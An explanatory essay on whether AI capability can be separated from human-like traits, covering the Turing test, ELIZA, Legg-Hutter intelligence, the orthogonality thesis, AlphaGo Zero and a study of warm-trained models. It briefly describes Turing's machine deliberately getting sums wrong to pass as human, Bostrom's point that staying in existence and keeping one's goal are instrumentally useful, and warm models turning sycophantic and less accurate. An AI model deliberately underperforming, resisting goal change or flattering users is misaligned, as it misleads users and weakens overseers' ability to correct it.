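# Whether AI capability can be separated from human-like traits, and how human-like portrayals distort estimates of AI progress

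## Which human-like traits are at issue, and how machines came to be judged by them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving a theorem or translating a letter. There is no agreed measure of progress in AI, so people often judge a machine by how much it seems like a person. This mixes capability with human-like traits. Capability is what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it does it or what it seems like. Human-like traits are the features that make a machine seem like a person.

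Confusing capability with human-likeness can produce errors in both directions. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, can lead people to credit a machine with abilities it lacks. Anthropocentric bias is the habit of using human ways of thinking as the standard, so that people overlook real competence that works differently. Someone who calls a chess program weak because it searches millions of positions, as no grandmaster does, has this bias.

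Most of the current argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to predict text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of the argument also concerns how close these systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, mainly over which tasks count and which people AI is compared with. The definition used here concerns what AI can do, so a system could meet it without a face or feelings, unless those turn out to be necessary for the tasks.

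### Six traits under one word

"Human-like" runs together at least six things:

- Appearance or voice: a face, a body, a way of moving or speaking.
- Fluent conversation: replies in ordinary language that fit what came before.
- Emotion, which may mean showing a feeling or having one. A program can print a line of sympathy either way.
- Consciousness: having experiences at all, so that it feels like something to be the system.
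- Agency: pursuing goals over many steps by choosing actions, with little direction from people.
- A human pattern of strengths and weaknesses: finding hard what people find hard, and easy what they find easy. A pocket calculator plainly lacks this.

An observer can directly check a system's appearance, conversation and pattern of abilities, but not its consciousness or felt emotion. Agency is hard to classify because it is partly a capability: finishing a month-long project unaided is an accomplishment as well as a resemblance to humans. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) describe a related distinction that psychologists make between agency (planning, self-control) and experience (pain, pleasure, consciousness). They point out that crediting a system with one does not commit anyone to crediting it with the other.

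In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, the robot researchers Phillips and de Visser (2026) distinguish human-likeness, which a designer builds into a machine, from anthropomorphism, which is something an observer does. They imagine a robot with eyes that backs away when a person approaches. One onlooker may conclude that it is frightened and another that it is being polite, even though both are looking at the same design.

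A chatbot's text can suggest nearly all the traits at once. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) coded 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection, plus answers to 100 prompts written to draw out human-like language, and sorted what they found into 17 behaviours. They classed an apology for confusion as social etiquette, "Glad you enjoyed it!" as enthusiasm, and a report of having made several changes as decision-making. They say they interpreted the text generously, and they counted "I see" as a reference to having a body. Still, a reader who finds all these behaviours in the same text has little reason to treat conversation, emotion and agency as separate.

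### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for judging machines by their resemblance to people, and it is more careful than its reputation suggests. He thought that settling "Can machines think?" by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a party game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he has a man play the woman's part, which is closer to what people now call the Turing test, where the task is to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone.

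Turing chose typed messages to exclude appearance and voice. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and did not want to penalise it "for its inability to shine in beauty competitions". He kept conversation because it lets the interrogator probe almost any subject, and he included sample questions that called for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

But the game also rewards a machine for matching the human pattern of abilities, even when that means hiding one of the things it does best. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he explains later that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it is a machine.

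Turing knew that a machine might fail his test because it did something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly too. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine can play the game well anyway. The test is therefore informative mainly when the machine passes, because a failure could mean either that the machine is weak or just that it is unlike us. As Freire and colleagues note, Turing did not claim that passing logically guarantees thought. He replaced the search for definitions with a comparison that people could carry out.

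Turing believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. This is a modest standard, since the machine only has to fool the interrogator at least three times in ten. He considered the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he thought that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

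Turing treated consciousness separately. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this standard would let each of us be certain only of our own mind, and that people avoid this problem by politely assuming that everyone thinks. He then imagined an oral examination in which a machine defends the wording of its sonnet, explaining why a comparison to a winter's day would not work. He thought Jefferson would be unlikely to dismiss such good answers as an easy trick. Turing granted that consciousness is mysterious, but he did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

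Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, object that Turing's formulation presupposes a comparison with people, and they cite later critics who argue that the test measures the simulation of human-likeness. Turing's arithmetic example supports their criticism. The criticism has less force against his oral examination example, where a good answer requires some grasp of the subject as well as a human manner. Researchers still run versions of the game, now with language models.

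### ELIZA

Sixteen years after Turing's paper, a very simple program showed how little machinery a passable conversation needs. Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that answered typed English with typed English. It worked by matching keywords and templates. Weizenbaum traces what happens when a user types "You are very helpful":

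1. The program scans the sentence, finds the keyword "you" and swaps it for "I". The text now reads "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the templates stored under that keyword, in order. One looks for the words "I remind you of" and fails. The next looks for "I are" with anything on either side. It matches, and leaves "very helpful" as the final piece.
3. It drops that piece into a stock phrase and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".
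4. It notes which stock phrase it has used, so that the next sentence of the same form gets a different one.

The meaning of "helpful" plays no part. Any other words in that position would come back the same way.

A few refinements made the replies more lifelike. The program ranked keywords, so in a sentence such as "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranked "I" and triggered a question about whom in particular the user had in mind. If a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something stored from an earlier sentence containing "my". At the end of the best-known transcript, the user types "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has to do with her boyfriend having made her come here. The question reads like insight, but the program was reusing a stored phrase because nothing else matched. The largest dictionary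 Weizenbaum had tried held about fifty keywords.

Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users make the same kind of assumption, supplying the knowledge and reasoning that the program lacks.

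Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no numbers, and he asked in the same passage what experimental design would make the observation rigorous. The more famous story concerns his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months and asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) traces the story through his writings of 1967 and 1976. In 1976 he concluded that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The secretary's behavior, at least, is weak evidence for that, because she knew she was typing to a machine. Wanting privacy is evidence of emotional involvement, which is compatible with an accurate view of what the program could do. Berry and Ciston also found archive versions of the famous transcript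 with different wording, which suggests that somebody tidied it up before publication.

The name "ELIZA effect" has stuck all the same. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Berry and Ciston quote, defined it in 1995 as people's susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols". The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever doubt that ELIZA is a good model for today's systems. They argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues, who discuss this argument, answer that better performance might just make the illusion stronger. Conversation alone cannot settle the disagreement because, as Weizenbaum had already said, the crucial test of understanding is whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. ELIZA failed that test,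 since it threw away nearly everything the user typed.

### When people see a mind in a machine

The same person may plead with a car one morning and simply drive it the next. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that three factors govern when people anthropomorphise.

One explanation for why people attribute human traits to objects is called elicited agent knowledge. People know themselves and other people better than anything else, and they apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar object when something about it reminds them of a person. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes a driving-simulator study in which a voice, a name and a gender were enough for riders to treat a driverless car as having a mind.

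Effectance motivation is the wish to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. Attributing intentions to a gadget that behaves erratically is one way to make sense of it. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) asked 32 people to rate 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some read that the owner could program Clocky to either run away or jump on the sleeper. Others read that Clocky would do one or the other and that the owner could not choose which. Across the gadgets, raters attributed more mind, will and emotion to the unpredictable versions, with an average of 2.02 versus 1.69 on a seven-point scale. The difference is statistically significant, but both averages are near the "not at all" end, so raters attributed little of these traits even to the unpredictable gadgets.

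Sociality motivation is the desire for company. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) reported that lonelier people attributed more human qualities to gadgets, including Clocky. Epley ranks this factor above the others, according to Chicago Booth, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (Bartz and colleagues, 2016) found the link again in a sample of 178. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated the work as a Registered Report, in which reviewers approve the plan before the results exist, and found insufficient evidence for the link.

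A chatbot would seem to invite anthropomorphism on all three counts, because it writes in the first person, nobody can predict its next sentence exactly, and it is always available to talk. Technical knowledge gives limited protection, at least against using anthropomorphic language. Ibrahim and Cheng used a language model to check whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of a system's name in paper abstracts. Among computer science abstracts on language models, the share with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from just over 40 per cent in January 2023 to 48 per cent in December 2024. This measures only wording, and a researcher may write that a model "understands" purely for convenience.

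### Four kinds of machine

Capability and human-likeness can vary separately, and existing machines fill all four combinations.

| | Weak | Capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like** | ELIZA: converses, understands nothing | A current chatbot: converses, and also writes working software |
| **Not human-like** | A thermostat: switches the heating on and off | A protein-structure predictor: works out a molecule's shape from its chemical sequence |

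The table is coarse. A current chatbot is human-like in conversation and in the emotion it displays, but its pattern of abilities is unlike any person's and its consciousness is in dispute. The protein predictor shows that a machine can be very good at one hard task without seeming human, which leaves open whether a machine could be good at nearly everything without seeming human. General capability may require a body or feelings, or may bring goals of its own. The first question is therefore whether the traits can be separated from capability at the level of AGI, as they clearly can in narrower machines. The second is whether confusing human-likeness with capability distorts people's estimates of AI progress, and if so, in which direction.

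## The view that capability does not depend on human-like traits

People who think that general capability needs no human-like traits usually begin with a definition of intelligence. If intelligence can be defined without mentioning people, then traits such as a face or feelings are at most one of several routes to it. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have made the most thorough attempt at such a definition.

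### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from ten definitions of human intelligence, chosen for their similar perspective. In each, an individual with incomplete knowledge of its surroundings succeeds or fails at something. Legg and Hutter summarized this as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their definition does not mention reasoning, planning or memory. They treat intelligence as the effect of whichever such capacities an agent has, and they allow that people may lack some of them.

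Legg and Hutter describe every task mathematically as an exchange of signals. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. A cleverer agent would also keep count of the results in case the coins are biased. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test can be described this way.

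The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history of the exchange so far and gives the next action.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
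- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on some fixed computer, the reference machine. Mathematicians call this length the Kolmogorov complexity of μ.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ, a capital upsilon, is the weighted total.

The environments in E need weights because there are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests already depend on this principle. A test-taker asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should write 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

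A toy case with only three environments shows how the sum works.

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Third | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.6625 | 0.5125 |

Agent A's total is 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.0125 = 0.6625, and agent B's is 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1125 = 0.5125. A's total is higher because A does well on the most heavily weighted scores. On a plain average of the three scores, B would be ahead by 0.67 to 0.60.

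The measure is meant for general ability, so a system that excels only at a narrow task scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very high in one fairly complex environment, which has a small weight, and low everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. A protein-structure predictor would do badly for the same reason as Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter are not sure that people would do very well either, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

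The formula does not refer to a face, feelings or consciousness. Any system that can receive and send signals can serve as π, and Legg and Hutter include "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard" among their examples. They objected that definitions mentioning consciousness or imagination only move the problem to defining those terms. They also avoided assuming that an agent understands language. It learns its task from the reward, much as a dog learns a trick from treats, so it needs no instructions.

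Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence retains one human-like trait, the pursuit of goals, at least in the thin sense that every agent in their formula is there to collect reward. They argue on practical grounds that a system with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would make no difference to anything. Their definition does separate capability from appearance, conversation, emotion, consciousness and the human pattern of strengths. These other human-like traits can still help an agent earn reward in some environments. An environment that rewards an agent for keeping a lonely person company will favour warmth, just as a chess environment favours looking ahead.

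### The choice hidden in the weights

Suppose the weights in the toy case are reversed, with 1/8 for the first environment and 1/2 for the third. Although neither agent has changed, agent A's total falls to 0.3625 and agent B's rises to 0.6625, which was A's total before.

This could happen because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. An environment that takes three bits to describe on one reference machine might take one bit on another. Legg and Hutter knew this but considered it minor, because any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translating program. Switching machines therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for reasonable machines. But even a small difference can matter, because each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Two bits were enough to reverse the toy ranking, and ten bits change a weight about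 a thousandfold.

Hutter himself later helped to show how bad this can get. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, the theoretical agent that has the highest possible universal intelligence. AIXI considers every environment it might be in, weights them by simplicity, updates on what it observes and takes the action with the best expected reward. No real computer could run it. Leike and Hutter's construction goes as follows:

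1. Pick any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to the policy, and pays zero reward forever after the first departure from it.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight.

An AIXI built on that machine follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that the threat is empty. Leike and Hutter prove that such an AIXI can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on the original machine. They also prove that any policy a computer can follow gets arbitrarily close to the highest possible score on some reference machine, and they give "do nothing" as an example. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

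Leike and Hutter call these reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a principle that picks out the natural ones. Markus Müller looked for one in 2010 by trying to average over all machines according to how easily they imitate each other, but found that no stable average exists. Requiring a machine to be easy to translate into a standard one doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and recommends making the agent explore more, for instance through Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts for a while as though one randomly drawn hypothesis were true. Exploration can help an agent recover from a bad starting assumption, but it doesn't change the weights in the scoring formula.

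Other critics reject the simplicity weighting altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions across many environments but argues that Occam's razor is not a persuasive basis for the definition.

These objections weaken the claim to have found one neutral scale more than the claim that intelligence can be defined without reference to people. No choice of reference machine adds a term for consciousness, but the choice can introduce human standards through the weights it gives to environments. If environments full of human small talk had the shortest programs on the chosen machine, an agent would need to get on with people to score well. Any practical test has to make a choice of this kind, since the exact value of Υ is not computable. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness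 (2011) describe the measure as "non-anthropocentric" and set out to approximate it, but they acknowledge that building a usable test from it is not straightforward.

### Intelligence without human goals

Legg and Hutter's agents pursue reward, and the environment determines what earns it. This leaves open what a very capable machine would pursue if it had goals of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Bostrom disagrees with the many people who expect a very capable machine to want roughly what an intelligent person wants.

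Nick Bostrom argues that a search for good plans can serve any goal, so improving the search does not by itself change the goal. He imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and others that calculate digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible. More intelligence would make the first AI better at counting sand.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it leaves open how hard it would be to give a machine a particular goal. Bostrom thinks people could still predict a good deal about a superintelligent machine. They might know what its designers intended, or reason that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence,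 are useful for almost any final goal. If the machine began as a copy of a human brain, it might inherit human motives. A language model trained on human writing may loosely resemble that last case.

One old objection is that reason leads to moral insight, so a mind clever enough to make paperclips on a large scale would also see that they aren't worth making. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) links this hope to the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, and places Bostrom closer to David Hume, who held that one can be skilled at choosing means to any end. If Hume is right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, the objection fails, because a machine could believe that paperclips are worthless and still make them.

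Bostrom also offers arguments that do not depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or high intelligence might not bring those beliefs. The machine might also be so alien that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires. He also discusses Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that but says the man need not be unintelligent, since he could plan flawlessly around his odd preference.

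The replies succeed largely because Bostrom has defined intelligence narrowly. That is reasonable if the question is what a machine could do to the world, but the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that general capability includes more than planning. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) examines their objection. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. People can reflect on whether their goals are worth having, and Häggström accepts that a machine unable to do so would fail this definition. A machine that could do so might change its goals.

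The disagreement is about whether reflection would change an agent's final goal. A possible answer in Bostrom's paper is that an agent has a reason to protect its present goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips could write an excellent essay on ethics and still keep its goal, because changing it would mean fewer paperclips. This argument is convincing for an agent that has one goal and knows exactly what it is. Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and suggests that this may be because they do not know precisely what those values are. A machine with equally unclear goals might let them drift too, but the thesis gives no reason to expect that they would drift towards human values.

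A more technical objection is that the goals an intelligent machine can have may depend on its environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong reading of the thesis, on which nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak reading, on which nearly any pairing is possible in at least one environment. The paper offers counterexamples only to the strong reading. Bostrom's own discussion suggests a possible counterexample, in which other agents can inspect a machine's goals and will only make deals with machines that value keeping promises. A clever machine in that environment has a reason to start valuing promises for their own sake.

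The weak reading of the thesis is enough to support the view that capability does not depend on human-like motives, because that view requires only one possible machine that is capable but lacks such motives. But the thesis is only about motives, so it does not show that an intelligent machine could do without goals, a body, or consciousness.

### The space of possible minds

Bostrom introduces his thesis with an image that other writers have also used, a space containing every possible mind. Human minds form a small, tight cluster in that space. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains have the same layers and the same types of neuron, and they are close neighbours in the space of possible minds. People's sense of how much minds can differ comes from comparing people with each other, so it is unreliable for other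 kinds of mind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Bostrom quotes, used old science-fiction magazine covers in 2008 to illustrate the mistake of assuming that other minds share human traits. The covers sometimes showed a giant insect-like monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman, but it depends on who is looking at her, and an insect would have no reason to share human tastes. Bostrom adds that an AI could be stranger than such a monster. An alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring because it had evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox similarly argued in 2012 that humanity fills only a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

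Bostrom notes that people overrate programs such as ELIZA. He adds that they underestimate the machinery behind seeing and walking because they do both without effort.

This is a strong argument about what is possible, but a weaker guide to what engineers will build. Developers do not draw minds at random, so the size of a region is little evidence of how likely they are to build a mind in it. They train language models on human writing, which could keep at least the models' behaviour close to the human cluster. It is also conceivable that all highly capable minds share features that less capable ones lack, which would make the capable part of the space much smaller than the whole. Reasoning about the space cannot rule this out, so cases where researchers measured ability and human-likeness separately are useful.

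### Likeness and ability measured apart

AlphaGo Zero is a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned partly from the games of human experts and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* describes how it became its own teacher:

1. The program plays against itself. It chooses each move by searching ahead, with a neural network to guide the search.
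2. The network then trains on those games, learning to predict which moves the search selected and who won.
3. The improved network makes the search stronger, so the next games are better training material.

After three days of learning without human help, AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 and came up with new moves along the way, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). It also needed less hardware, using four specialised chips compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee Sedol, according to Scientific American.

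DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games and, for comparison, trained another network on them. The second network was better at predicting human experts' moves but weaker at playing Go. Measuring progress by resemblance to experts would therefore have ranked the two in the wrong order. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis attributed AlphaGo Zero's strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

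Such a result is easier to get in Go because the rules are complete and determine who has won, so a program can practise without anyone telling it what good play looks like. No comparable rules determine whether a report is useful or whether an angry customer has been calmed. AlphaGo Zero also lacked nearly every human-like trait from the start, so the comparison is evidence about the human pattern of play and little else.

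*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes Maia, a chess program designed to make the moves people make. Existing engines were poor at this because their makers had built them to win. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Maia uses a customised version of AlphaZero, a system in the same family as AlphaGo Zero, but the researchers trained it on human games. It matched human moves much more often than existing engines did. The researchers could also tune it to a particular skill level, and they extended the work to predicting when a player was about to blunder.

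Matching human behaviour and performing well are separate goals, and developers have to decide which one they are training a system for. When the chess program Maia imitates a beginner, a closer match means more of the beginner's mistakes, much as Turing's imaginary machine had to get its sums wrong to pass for a person. The two goals do not always conflict, since a program that imitated grandmasters well would play very good chess. McIlroy-Young and colleagues say that the relation between a system's performance and its match with human behaviour is still poorly understood.

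Much of the human-likeness of chatbots lies in emotional expression, which board games don't test. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured how changing this trait affects accuracy. They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations and had a language model make each one warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a small Llama model to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models came across as warmer.

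Next, they asked the original and warm versions the same questions with checkable answers. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, which is large given that the original models were wrong 4 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which fits some conditions better than others. The 7.43-point average is the safer figure for plain questions.

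The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. The gap was about 11 points when the user included a wrong belief with the question, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France.

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth itself caused the extra errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but smaller and less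 consistent effect.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard tests, one of broad knowledge and one of school mathematics, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. So most of the warm models seem to have retained the originals' knowledge but become less likely to state it when it might disappoint someone. The standard tests alone would not have revealed this change.

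This evidence is mixed for the view that capability does not depend on human-like traits. It counts against the idea that a more human manner improves answers, since the friendlier models were less reliable. But changing the models' manner also changed their accuracy, so the two are not fully independent. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link may come from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind, and that models learn both habits together. They think training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might break the link. All five models date from 2024, and a developer with more elaborate training methods might already do better.

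### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it by working with Claude, the company's language model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed all the steps.

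Proving a theorem has less to do with seeming human than almost any other accomplishment. A proof checker tests only whether each step is valid, so charm makes no difference. The truth of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't depend on whether Claude is conscious or whether anyone enjoys talking to it.

The proof is less clear evidence than AlphaGo Zero's victories that capability can exist without human-like traits, because Claude learned from human text, including centuries of written mathematics, and Alpöge guided the work. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) quotes him as saying that he discovered the proof "working with Claude", which does not reveal how much either of them contributed. An earlier result had a similar history. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, but had produced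 a new finding about related mathematics in the process. The company presented this as an example of AI extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. It also wrote that Claude "was surprised by its own finding", a reminder that the same system presents itself in a very human way.

Claude's fluency and its mathematical ability both came from training on human writing, so the proof doesn't show whether the mathematical ability could exist without the fluency. A cleaner test would copy the design of AlphaGo Zero and train a system to prove theorems without any human text. Lean could check each attempt without a person's help, roughly as the rules of Go determine who won a game. If the system learned to prove deep theorems from that signal alone, its mathematical ability would not have come from imitating people, though someone would still have to choose which theorems were worth proving.

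## The view that intelligence needs a body, emotion or consciousness

Some philosophers and scientists hold that general intelligence, unlike skill at mathematics, depends on having a body, on emotion or on conscious experience. A theorem prover that learned without human text would have no body and, as far as anyone could tell, no feelings, but they would not count it as much of a precedent for general intelligence without these traits. The three claims have different supporters, and one may be true while the others are false. Each can mean either that no intelligence of any kind is possible without the trait or only that human intelligence depends on it. In the second case, a machine might achieve the same results in a different way.

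### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the 1960s, while teaching at MIT. Researchers there hoped to give computers common sense by storing facts, and Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory, thought a few million would be enough. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls suspecting that the real problem was determining which facts mattered in a given situation, rather than storing them.

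Minsky's remedy was the frame, which lists the facts normally relevant to a typical situation, such as a birthday party. Dreyfus objected that a program would first have to recognise that the situation was a birthday party. To do that it would need a second frame, then a third to recognise when the second applied, and so on without end. The same difficulty arises whenever something changes, because the program must work out which of its stored facts still hold. Philosophers call this the frame problem.

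Dreyfus's example is a bet on a horse race. A bettor can usually rely on the horse's age, its past results and the jockey. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. Experienced gamblers recognize that such facts matter when they come across them. No list of relevant facts could be complete, since almost anything can be relevant to anything else.

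Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem through skilled coping, which means dealing with familiar surroundings from practice, without consulting facts about them. He took this account from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners, attends to the marks on the blackboard and opens a window when the room gets warm. Past experience has changed how the room looks to the teacher, so what matters stands out. What stands out also depends on a person's needs, size and way of moving. Dreyfus concluded that a machine could learn to act intelligently in our world only if its program included a model of a body very like ours, with our pleasures, pains and cultural background. He thought such models "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

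Language models have greatly weakened this argument, at least for tasks that people can put into words. A current chatbot has no simulated body, yet it can explain why the goldenrod allergy matters if the racecourse runs past a field of goldenrod. Dreyfus was right about Minsky's method, though. Language models adjust billions of numerical connections through practice, which is closer to Dreyfus's own picture of skill than to looking up facts in frames. Reynolds (2024), in *Framing the Predictive Mind*, argues that the frame problem deserves another look as a difficulty for theories on which the mind works by predicting its input.

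Dreyfus's conclusion is also narrower than it first appears, because he was asking what it would take for things to matter to a machine as they matter to people. A machine with other needs could find other things significant and still be intelligent.

### Brooks, Moravec and the order of difficulty

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed the physical grounding hypothesis in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). It holds that an intelligent system must connect to the physical world through sensors and motors. Brooks had no interest in typed input and output because they lack this connection. He also argued that a robot has little need for an internal description of its surroundings, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot only has to sense it often enough.

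His robot Allen worked this way. Its lowest control layer moved it away from obstacles. A second layer chose a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third made it head for distant places. The lower layers kept running while the higher ones steered. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then move away without hitting anything, although no part of the program contained a plan for crossing a room.

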